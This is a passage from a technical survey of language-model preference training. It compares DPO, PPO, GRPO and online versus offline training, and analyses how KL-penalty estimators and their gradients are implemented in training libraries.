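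With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and pairs labeled by the reward model ArmoRM, this raised the win rate from 40.8 to 50.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and from 36.2 to 43.3 percent on Arena-Hard. The responses were about 20 percent longer on AlpacaEval 2, but the length-controlled win rate also rose, from 38.2 to 47.4 percent. However, the MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. With labels from PairRM it fell from 8.0 to 7.4, and the Se-DPO model scored over 9 in writing but only 3.9 in mathematics.

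These gains show that token rewards can help redistribute the training signal, but not that they identify the words that matter to people. The small network learns by minimizing the same preference loss, so it can favor tokens that already separate the two responses, regardless of why one was preferred. Earlier research had found that token rewards overweight punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the early stage of training, because the ranking of tokens by reward size gradually settles, but a settled ranking can still be wrong. The benefit also depended on the length of the initial period. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the Arena-Hard win rate was 28.8 percent when this period took up the default 4 percent of training, 22.8 percent when it took up 20 percent, and 22.1 percent without it, compared with 23.2 percent for DPO.

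A log-ratio reward can also serve as a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution and normally needs expensive labels for each step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a log-ratio reward on whole solutions labeled correct or incorrect, then uses it to compute rewards for the steps. The method outperformed its baselines on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and adding step labels did not improve it.

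PRIME, short for Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, uses such rewards in reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates the implicit reward model on the policy's latest solutions and combines the token rewards with a reward for the correctness of the final answer. The updates reduce the mismatch between training data and new responses, which hurt implicit rewards in the studies above, and the final-answer reward does not depend on the token rewards. A better policy would therefore show that the token rewards are useful under these conditions, but it would not show that a step with a high reward is correct.

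*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the step rewards more directly on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model locates errors in solutions. With Qwen3-0.6B, the DPO reward had an F1 score of 27.8 out of 100, and a log-ratio reward trained on correct and incorrect solutions scored 25.4. Gao and colleagues then changed how they trained the log-ratio reward. At every token, they averaged the log-ratios up to that point and trained this average to predict whether the finished solution would be correct. This raised the F1 score to 39.1.

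The new training helped less when the reward was used only to choose among complete solutions. Accuracy was 28.1 percent, compared with 25.1 for the DPO reward and 26.3 for the other log-ratio reward. This would be expected if ordinary training determines the total reward more accurately than the rewards for individual steps. GRPO training with the new reward also produced a better policy, with an average accuracy of 16.3 percent compared with 14.0 for the DPO reward. The results were reported by the method's developers and obtained with a very small model, but they suggest that the poor step rewards are due at least partly to the training objective rather than the log-ratio itself.

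## DPO compared with PPO, and offline compared with online training

DPO's peculiarities matter most if they make its policies worse than those PPO would produce from the same preferences. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2023, partly because comparisons of the two methods usually change more than the loss. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses (offline training), while PPO trains on responses that the policy generates and a reward model scores during training (online training). The experimenters may also have tuned one method more carefully than the other.

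### The first comparisons

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues claimed that DPO, with almost no tuning, does at least as well as PPO. They tested this on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the smallest test, GPT-2-large was trained to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference model, even against PPO runs trained on the true reward. But the RLHF optimum for the true reward has the highest true reward of any policy at its KL divergence from the reference model, so DPO could not have beaten those PPO runs if they had reached it. DPO's higher reward therefore shows that PPO optimized its objective poorly, possibly because of its tuning.

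For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates were 36 percent for DPO and 26 percent for PPO. For the third task, dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tested a public PPO model, but it did no better than an untrained one. They instead used best-of-128 sampling as a rough estimate of what PPO could achieve, and DPO matched or beat it.

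In 2024, Xu and colleagues found instead that PPO outperformed DPO. When they trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with each method, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better in 42 percent of comparisons and DPO's better in 30 percent, with the rest tied. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, 99.5 percent of PPO's responses were safe, compared with 55.4 percent of DPO's.

Changing the data removed most of that difference in safety. DPO's rate rose to 71.8 percent when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the dataset before DPO. It rose to 95.8 percent when they also dropped the pairs in which both responses had the same safety label, the kind of pair that reduced refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. Iterative DPO with a learned reward model reached 99.9 percent. PPO's responses were still more helpful than iterative DPO's.

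The effect of tuning is clearest on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The table shows how often policies based on Code Llama 34B solved a problem with at least one of five programs. Each PPO row adds one change to the row above it.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
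| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + normalized advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + reference model that slowly follows the policy | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO would have easily beaten the first PPO configuration, but the last configuration solved more than twice as many of the hardest problems as iterative DPO did. On dialogue, the same changes raised PPO's score on an independent reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718. DPO scored 0.611, so even untuned PPO was ahead. With a 7-billion-parameter model, tuned PPO still solved slightly fewer APPS problems than supervised fine-tuning alone.

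In the programming experiments, the two methods also trained on different data. PPO used the test result for each program the model wrote. Iterative DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect programs, and when the model had not written a correct one, Xu and colleagues took a solution from the dataset. On CodeContest, a harder set of problems, plain DPO used only programs from the dataset, and the resulting model wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved nothing. Iterative DPO solved 3.2 percent of the test problems, supervised fine-tuning 15.2 percent and PPO 22.4 percent. These results are a reason to avoid running DPO on programs unlike the model's own, but they don't show how much of the poor performance came from the DPO loss function.

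*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a broader comparison, found a much smaller difference. It varied the algorithm, the preference data and the reward model for a single starting model, Tülu 2 13B, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average on all five datasets compared, but by only 0.7 points. It was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, with the average after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets.

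A better reward model improved PPO's results only slightly. When a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced one with 13 billion parameters, the gain from best-of-N sampling rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but the average score after PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of PPO's improvement was in grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53 to 58 percent. Malik and colleagues later found the same pattern with newer models.

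### The same loss with fixed and fresh responses

Ivison and colleagues used the same preference data for DPO and PPO, but PPO still used a different loss and trained the model on its own responses. To isolate the effect of the responses, Tang, Guo and colleagues used the IPO loss for both online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024).

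They adapted the gold-standard design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A preference model with 11 billion parameters labeled four public datasets in place of human judges. The datasets covered summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena conversations. Offline training used these labels directly. Online training first used them to fit a smaller preference model, which then labeled pairs of new responses from the policy. Both the policy and the smaller preference model had 770 million parameters.

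Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and usually had a higher win rate at a given KL divergence too. Unequal tuning is unlikely to be the reason, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths for offline training but only one configuration for online training. Earlier work had, however, tuned that configuration on the summarization task. They then tested five explanations for the gap.

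Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because of coverage, meaning that the policy generates a wider range of responses than the dataset contains. They saved all the pairs and labels from an online run and used them for offline training. Using the pairs in their original order repeats the online run step by step. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared on every dataset except Chatbot Arena, where the result stayed close to the online one, even though the policy saw the same responses and labels. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. So for most of the datasets, it mattered whether the policy trained on a response around the time it would have produced it.

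Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training did worse than online training because the responses in the fixed datasets were too poor to learn from. They generated new pairs with the final online policy, whose responses were much better, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the supervised fine-tuned model only slightly, leaving it far worse than the policy that generated the data. In theory, the optimum should be better than that policy. They suspect that this prediction fails because the theory assumes that the policy generating the data can produce every possible response.

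The separate preference models classified pairs more accurately than the implicit rewards of policies of the same size, which might explain why online training does better. But offline policies with higher accuracy did not have higher win rates. Offline policies classified 60 to 70 percent of the pairs in the dataset correctly and online policies fewer than 50 percent, yet the online policies wrote better responses.

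A policy can improve at classifying responses without improving at writing them. Suppose a policy writes response C 98 percent of the time, and A and B 1 percent of the time each. After training on a comparison in which A beat B, it might write C 98 percent of the time, A 1.9 percent and B 0.1 percent. The policy now ranks A above B, but it writes almost the same responses as before. If the training pairs came from the policy itself, nearly all of them would include C, and training would directly change how often the policy writes it. Online training also keeps changing the pairs as the policy changes, so the policy never trains many times on the same set.

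Tang and colleagues also measured likelihood displacement. The likelihood of the dataset's winning responses fell in both online and offline training, but it fell more steeply offline.

The gap between online and offline training could come from losses that push one response up and the other down. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only raises the probability of the winning response. Online training was still better on most of the datasets, but offline training on the shuffled online data now matched it. The order of the data had mattered with IPO but did not with this loss. The squeezing effect may explain this difference, since shuffled data contain rejected responses to which the policy already assigns very low probability, and a loss that never pushes responses down avoids the effect.

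The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank slowly as policy size increased to 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online training and offline training on shuffled online data shrank faster on two of the three tasks tested. These experiments cannot show whether the trend would continue or level off in much larger models.

Tang and colleagues also tested which properties make a fixed dataset useful. They paired responses from the supervised fine-tuned model with responses from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps. Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the fine-tuned model, the starting point for training. A large difference in quality between the two responses did not help if both were unlike that model's output.

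### Why reinforcement learning should gain nothing

The advantage of online training is puzzling because its reward model learns from the same human comparisons that DPO uses, and responses sampled from the policy contain no new information about what people want. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalize this observation as a theorem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

Suppose the reward model can express exactly the scores β log(π/π_ref) that belong to policies in the policy class, and no others. Reward-model training and DPO then minimize the same loss over the same set of scores, so both can arrive at the score r̂ of some policy π̂. Reinforcement learning next looks for the optimal policy for r̂, which is

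π_ref(y|x) exp( r̂(x, y)/β ) = π_ref(y|x) × π̂(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = π̂(y|x)

The sum Z equals 1 because π̂ is already a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning therefore produces the same policy that DPO finds directly, but with much more work.

The theorem holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage. It assumes exact optimization and a policy class that contains the best policy. The second assumption fails in the example by Gopalan and colleagues. If several policies minimize the DPO loss, the two methods can still produce different ones.

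In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that online training outperformed offline training. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same DPO loss, starting model, hyperparameters and number of gradient steps for both methods. For online training, they sampled 25 responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. The online policies' win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less preference data. Online training could even improve a policy already trained with DPO, using a reward model trained on the same comparisons. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap, because they had spent a lot of time tuning it.

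Several of the usual explanations did not fit their results:

- Online training might keep the policy closer to the reference model. But both sides used the same form of regularization, and the hybrid method of Song and colleagues, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, does not fully close the gap.
- Additional samples might make the optimization easier, even if they contain no new information. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly changed the win rate.
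- Reward models might make better use of varied data than policies do. But online training still improved a DPO policy when all the preference data came from a single model.

Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones, both on familiar pairs and when choosing the best of several new responses. This agrees with what Lin and colleagues found on unfamiliar data, but it does not explain why two models that start from the same checkpoint and learn from the same comparisons differ.

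### The generation–verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a response can be simpler than writing one. A good summary may be easy to recognize by a few features, but to write one, a model needs next-token probabilities that account for the rewards of all possible continuations. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy.

They suggest that a neural network needs fewer comparisons to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even if its architecture can express both. Reward-model training would then find a simple reward, and reinforcement learning would only have to find the best policy for it. DPO has to search among all policies, including those that are optimal only for very complicated rewards. With unlimited preference data, the comparisons would fully determine the policy, and the advantage of online training should vanish.

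Under this account, online training should not help when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Online training raised the win rate by about one point at most. They also replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary. To judge by this measure, a model must in effect know the reference summary, in which case it could also write that summary. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

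The results of both tests have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so the same number of comparisons covers a much larger share of them, and the coverage theory of Song and colleagues would also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model takes the post and the summary as input but not the reference summary, so it may have been inaccurate, and no theory predicts that online training would gain much from an inaccurate reward model.

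There is also little direct evidence that summaries are harder to write than to judge. Swamy and colleagues report that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's responses about as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a larger one was no better. This suggests that judging summaries does not require a large model, but it leaves open whether writing them does.

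The theory is also incomplete, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge. If rewards and policies correspond one to one, there are equally many candidates of each, so the standard argument from statistical learning gives no reason to expect either to be easier to learn. The theory therefore depends on the tendency of neural networks to find simple functions first, which has several competing explanations. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that a DPO-trained model can learn to rank solutions without learning to write them, so fitting the comparisons need not be as hard as generation.

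Differences in the training data could explain one result from Swamy and colleagues just as well as their own hypothesis does. When the supervised fine-tuned model generated all the preference pairs and GPT-4o labeled them, a round of online training that started from this model only matched offline DPO. Both methods were then training on responses from the same model. Online training regained its advantage when it started from the DPO policy and used that policy's responses. One would expect this if part of the original gap came from human preference data that did not resemble the policy's own output, as the dataset experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest. Swamy and colleagues claim only to have found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others.

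### Online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO

If the choice of responses matters more than the loss, DPO should match reinforcement learning once it trains on newly generated responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They used one copy of the model to generate responses and trained another, copying the trained weights to the generator every s steps. Training is fully online if s = 1, offline if the generator never changes, and what they call semi-online in between.

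The model trained either on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, or on requests from real users, with a public reward model scoring the responses. DPO used a random pair of one correct and one incorrect solution for mathematics, and the responses with the highest and lowest rewards for user requests. The table compares these runs with fully online GRPO. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates with GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

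| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Updating the generator helped in every case, and for mathematics, updating it every 100 steps was enough. The difference between online DPO and GRPO was small by comparison. On Math500 it was 0.6 points, less than the standard error of either result, and each method scored higher on one of the other two benchmarks. The gains on user requests may be partly due to length, since the reward model gave longer responses higher scores and the policies learned to write them. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to limit this effect by choosing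 checkpoints using a length-corrected reward.

In this experiment, offline DPO used responses from the starting model, labeled by the same program or reward model as in online training. It therefore also had a separate judge, but it still performed worse than online training. If the generation–verification account is right, a simple judge must explain only part of online training's advantage, and the policy must also be trained on that judge's labels for the responses it currently produces.

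Training on fresh responses may also reduce likelihood displacement. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit in their online and semi-online runs from adding the likelihood term that had greatly improved DPO's mathematics results in Pang and colleagues' work. They attribute this to the chosen responses not losing much probability anyway.

The choice of loss still affects how carefully training must be configured. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly, and they made it more stable by increasing a small constant in the Adam optimizer. On mathematics problems, keeping the reference model fixed made responses more likely to become extremely short. On user requests, training with s = 100 was too unstable to use with their settings. GRPO was less stable when they divided its loss by response length, so they omitted that step. These results all come from one starting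 model, and another might need different settings.

The comparisons by Swamy and colleagues and Lanchantin and colleagues control the loss or the data, but they do not give each method the same total computation. Online training has to generate and score responses, and for human preferences it also requires training a reward model. Using more computation for offline training may not make up the difference, since Swamy and colleagues found that a second pass of offline DPO improved the policy less than a round of online training. Semi-online training takes less time than fully online training, because the generator can produce responses for the next s steps in parallel while the other copy trains. DPO also needs less memory per prompt than GRPO, since it trains on two responses instead of the whole group.

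## How the KL penalty is estimated and what gradient results

The claim that RLHF leads to π* assumes that the KL penalty has the correct gradient. Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, so training code estimates it instead, and some of these estimates give the wrong gradient.

### Three estimates of one divergence

Take a token that the policy has sampled, and let w be the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. Three estimates of the reverse KL, which Schulman (2020) discusses in *Approximating KL Divergence*, are in common use:

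K1 = −log w

K2 = (log w)² / 2

K3 = w − 1 − log w

Summing the values for all tokens gives an estimate for the whole response. K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of the divergence, so its average is exactly right, but it is noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that such an estimate can even be negative, although the divergence never is. K2 is never negative, but its average is slightly off. K3 adds w − 1 to K1. The average of w under the policy is Σ π × (π_ref/π) = 1, so the added term averages zero, and it usually cancels much of K1's noise.

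Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true reverse KL is 0.193.

| Estimate | Value if the policy samples A | Value if it samples B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

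For measuring the divergence, K3 is clearly the best of the three here. Training, however, needs the gradient.

### Placing the estimate in the reward or in the loss

Early RLHF work put K1 in the reward, and GRPO later popularized putting K3 in the loss (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*). The policy gradient treats an estimate in the reward as a fixed number, like any other part of the reward, whereas an estimate in the loss is differentiated with respect to the parameters θ.

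Write k(y) for the estimate. Its average is Σ π(y) k(y), and both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇E[k] = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k ∇ log π ]

The gradient of the expected estimate, E[k], is the sum of E[∇k] and E[k ∇ log π]. Putting the estimate in the loss produces only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed, even though changing θ also changes how often the policy samples them. Putting it in the reward produces only the second. An unbiased estimate therefore has the right gradient if the code includes both terms or if the missing one is zero.

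In the two-token example, let θ be the logit of A and keep the logit of B fixed. Raising θ slightly changes log π at a rate of 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, so the true gradient is

0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) = 0.222

A training step subtracts the gradient, so a positive gradient moves the probability of A from 0.8 back toward 0.5. The table shows the average gradient for each configuration.

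| Estimate | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0 | 0.222 |
| K2 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| K3 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

K1 in the loss contributes 0.2 to the gradient whenever the policy samples A and −0.8 whenever it samples B. These contributions average to zero over the policy's samples, so the penalty adds noise to training without keeping the policy close to the reference. Because this term averages to zero, K1 in the reward gives the entire gradient of the KL divergence in expectation. K2 works in the loss because differentiating it gives log(π/π_ref) ∇ log π, the same expression that K1 produces in the reward for a single token.

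K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model. It penalizes B by 0.584 and A by only 0.095, so the policy learns to avoid B, which it already produces too rarely. K1 would instead give B a bonus of 0.916. If the code puts K3 in both the reward and the loss, the two terms add up to the true gradient, 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222. With K2 in both, the terms add up to about 0.17, which is the gradient of K2's average, a biased estimate of the KL divergence.

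### Where K3 in the loss leads

The value 0.300 is the gradient of the forward KL, which for two tokens is π(A) − π_ref(A). Tang and Munos (2025) prove in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that K3 in the loss always has this gradient when the response is a single token. (They call the forward KL the "reverse KL".) They describe the regularizing effect as incidental. The estimate −log w + λ(w − 1) has the right average for every λ, but in the loss its gradient is λ times that of the forward KL. All the regularization therefore comes from the λ(w − 1) term, which was meant to reduce noise. Setting λ = 2 in the example would double the gradient to 0.600 and leave the estimated divergence at 0.193.

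Both divergences are smallest when the policy equals the reference model, but their optima differ once there is a reward. With a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the background example with three responses, this gives about (0.656, 0.206, 0.137) for β = 1, close to the RLHF optimum of (0.667, 0.2, 0.133). For β = 0.1 the difference is larger. The RLHF optimum gives the two worse responses a total probability of 0.1 percent, while the forward KL optimum gives them 6.7 percent.

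### Effects on later tokens

The reverse KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each position, along text that the policy writes. Choosing a token changes what follows it, so the gradient for a response is the expected value of

Σ_t ( Σ_{s≥t} log( π(y_s)/π_ref(y_s) ) ) ∇ log π(y_t)

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. A loss that treats each token separately keeps only the term with s = t. Suppose the policy and the reference model both start with A half the time and B half the time. They agree on everything after A, but have a divergence of 1 after B. The policy could reduce its divergence by choosing B less often, and the full gradient for B's logit is 0.25. The token-level loss gives zero for this choice, because the two models agree on the first token.

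K3 in the loss also fails to match the forward KL of whole responses. It follows the forward KL at each position, but the policy generates the preceding text, and the forward KL of whole responses requires text from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that K3's updates are not even a partial gradient of a sequence-level divergence.

### The errors in open-source code

Tang and Munos say these errors might affect TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source training projects, and they find the same loss design in the published pseudocode for GRPO. They first tested the consequences on a problem with 100 possible outputs. When they only minimized the divergence, it grew with K1 in the loss, and with K3 it fell more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, K3 led to the optimum for the forward KL instead of π*.

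With a language model, the error made little difference as long as the policy stayed close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems from the MATH dataset. With K3 in the loss, the policy earned about as much reward at a given KL as it did with the correct gradient. With K1 in the loss, it moved furthest from the reference for the same reward.

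The methods performed differently when Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the reverse KL between them, which was large at the start. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while using K3 in the loss made little progress. A gradient that also included the effects on later tokens reduced the divergence fastest.

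### Training with each configuration

Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The models wrote five solutions to each problem, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and a program checked the answers. β ranged from 0.05 to 1. In these runs, every update used responses from the current policy.

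Training was stable with K1 in the reward. K1 in the loss should have had the same effect as no penalty, and in some runs it did, but other runs became unstable. Shah and colleagues suspect that the noise it adds caused the instability. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse in both models at every β. With K3 in the loss, training was stable despite the estimator's bias.

Of the two stable configurations, K1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, was more accurate than K3 in the loss. For Qwen with β = 0.05, its accuracy was higher by a relative 6.21 percent on two mathematics tests and 19.06 percent on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the advantage was larger in mathematics (15.94 percent) than in the sciences (3.65 percent). The results therefore do not establish that the correct gradient mainly helps outside the training domain.

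Another run makes it less likely that the gain comes from some other property of K1. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen with K3 in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient. This configuration beat K3 in the loss alone and was the best of all on the science questions, while K1 in the reward was best in mathematics.

However, the comparisons hold β constant, and the same β does not give both methods the same penalty strength. In the two-token example, K3 in the loss pulls the policy back about a third harder than the correct gradient does. Since larger values of β lowered accuracy with both methods, K3 may have done worse partly because its penalty was stronger. Comparing policies at the same distance from the reference model, as Tang and Munos did for training reward, would remove this difference in strength, but the two configurations also differ in whether they count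 a token's effect on later tokens. Shah and colleagues found that the policy had lower entropy with K1 in the reward and lower forward KL with K3 in the loss, but they do not think either observation directly explains the difference in accuracy.

### Asynchronous training

Large training runs often generate responses and update the policy in parallel, which saves time but means the responses come from a policy several updates old. None of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient in this setting. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 and β = 0.005. Training stayed stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but became unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty.

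They saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a level of 10, where K1 in the reward again gave higher accuracy than K3 in the loss on every test. The difference in this setting can't be explained simply by one gradient being unbiased and the other not. The penalty may only need to pull reliably toward the reference model, which K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward fail to do even with fresh samples.

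### DeepSeek's correction

Ordinary GRPO training also uses old samples when it reuses a batch for several gradient steps, as PPO does. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from DeepSeek, multiplies K3 by ρ, PPO's ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and keeps the product in the loss.

The gradient of the product is easy to find, because ρw equals π_ref/π_old, which does not depend on the parameters. The terms with w drop out and leave

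ρ log( π/π_ref ) ∇ log π

This is the reverse KL gradient for one token, reweighted to account for the older policy. Multiplying by ρ matters even when the sample comes from the current policy, because ρ is then 1 but its derivative is not zero. That derivative supplies the term that K3 in the loss normally lacks. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) shows the same for a variant called K3++. The paper distinguishes this from treating ρ as a constant, which corrects for old samples but still gives the gradient of the forward KL.

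The correction also limits the influence of rare tokens. Suppose the policy gives B a probability of 0.01 and the reference model gives it 0.5, so w = 50. When the policy samples B, K3 in the loss multiplies ∇ log π by 1 − w = −49. The corrected version multiplies it by log 0.02, or about −3.9. DeepSeek attributes noisy updates and unstable training to K3's large, unbounded weights.

The problem is worse when code applies K3 to a whole response, since w is then the ratio of two response probabilities. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han et al., 2025) tests this on diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in any order and so have no natural next-token probabilities. On Sudoku, training stagnated with K3 in the loss and collapsed with K1. Training with K2, which has no exponential factor, was stable and earned the highest reward.

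DeepSeek's formula is correct only at the level of single tokens. It still leaves out each token's effect on later ones, and ρ does not correct for the older policy having written the preceding text. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens in the response, but Shah and colleagues warn that this product can be very noisy. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000. DeepSeek introduced the formula together with other measures to stabilize training, such as ignoring some responses that had become too unlikely under the current policy, so the model's performance does not show how much the formula contributed.

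*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a simpler fix that reports K3's value but uses K2's gradient. This gradient is correct for single tokens when the samples come from the current policy. When they come from an older policy, it is biased, though generally less than the gradient from using K1 or K3 in the loss.

### Why the wrong gradient became standard

One reason is that using K3 in the loss gives nearly the correct gradient when the policy is close to the reference model. The table compares the two gradients with respect to A's logit for several pairs of distributions over two tokens.

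| Reference probability of A | Policy's probability of A | Reverse KL gradient | Gradient of K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.222 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.490 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 1.727 | 0.499 |

When the policy is far from the reference model, the K3 penalty can be much too strong for a token that the policy has almost stopped producing but that has high probability under the reference model. This extra strength may help to preserve variety. The penalty can also be much too weak when the policy often produces a token that the reference model almost never does, which is the kind of change it should limit if a learned reward is unreliable on unfamiliar responses. A program that checks answers is less likely to be unreliable in this way, so the error probably does less harm in RLVR than with a reward model.

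The error is also hard to notice. K3's average is correct for fresh samples, so the logged KL estimate looks right, and training is usually stable. The penalty is often small too, which limits the harm from its wrong gradient. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

Forward KL may even be the better choice for some tasks. Zhang and Ba used GRPO, with a reference model that slowly follows the policy, to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine. To reduce noise, they computed the divergence exactly for the 32 most likely next tokens and sampled only from the rest. The table gives the average accuracy on seven question sets.

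| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a fixed reference model | 31.2% |
| Moving reference model, K3 in the loss | 34.8% |
| Moving reference model, reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Moving reference model, forward KL | 42.3% |
| Moving reference model, reverse KL with an added term that spreads probability | 42.5% |

The added term moves probability from the most likely tokens to the others. With it, the reverse KL performed as well as the forward KL, so the forward KL's advantage probably came from keeping the policy's choices more varied. The nearly exact forward KL also outperformed K3, even though K3's average gradient points in the same direction, which shows that noise was a serious problem.

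Zhang and Ba disagree with Shah and colleagues about where to place the penalty. They argue that applying it to the whole response penalizes each token for all later divergence, which does not help when responses are long and the reward is reliable. If the log-ratios of different tokens were independent, the noise in their sum would grow with the square root of the length, so it would be ten times as large for 10,000 tokens as for 100. In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues used solutions of at most 1,024 tokens, for which this problem is smaller.

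The direct evidence for Zhang and Ba's argument is weak. They compare their method with WARP, which uses a sequence-level penalty and a moving reference model. WARP reached only 10.6 percent, but PPO, which usually also puts the penalty in the reward, reached 30.3 percent, nearly as much as GRPO. So something else about the WARP run may have caused its low score.

### Settings in training libraries

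Training code still commonly puts K3 in the loss. *iGRPO* (2026), which trains models to improve on their own earlier attempts, does this and writes out the resulting gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation puts K3 in the loss. It recommends putting the penalty in the reward instead until libraries offer the importance-weighted K3.

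*What Broke & Why* also claims that K3 in the loss barely regularizes at a reasonable β. That description fits K1 in the loss much better. K3 can be too weak when the policy moves to tokens that have very low probability under the reference model. But in the two-token example it is stronger than the correct penalty, and it kept asynchronous training stable in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

Several libraries already support K1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues list the settings that select it:

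- In verl, the user turns on the option for a KL penalty in the reward and chooses the plain log-ratio as the penalty.
- In SkyRL, the user turns on the corresponding reward option and chooses K1 as the estimator.
- In OpenRLHF, the user chooses K1 and leaves the separate KL loss option unset.

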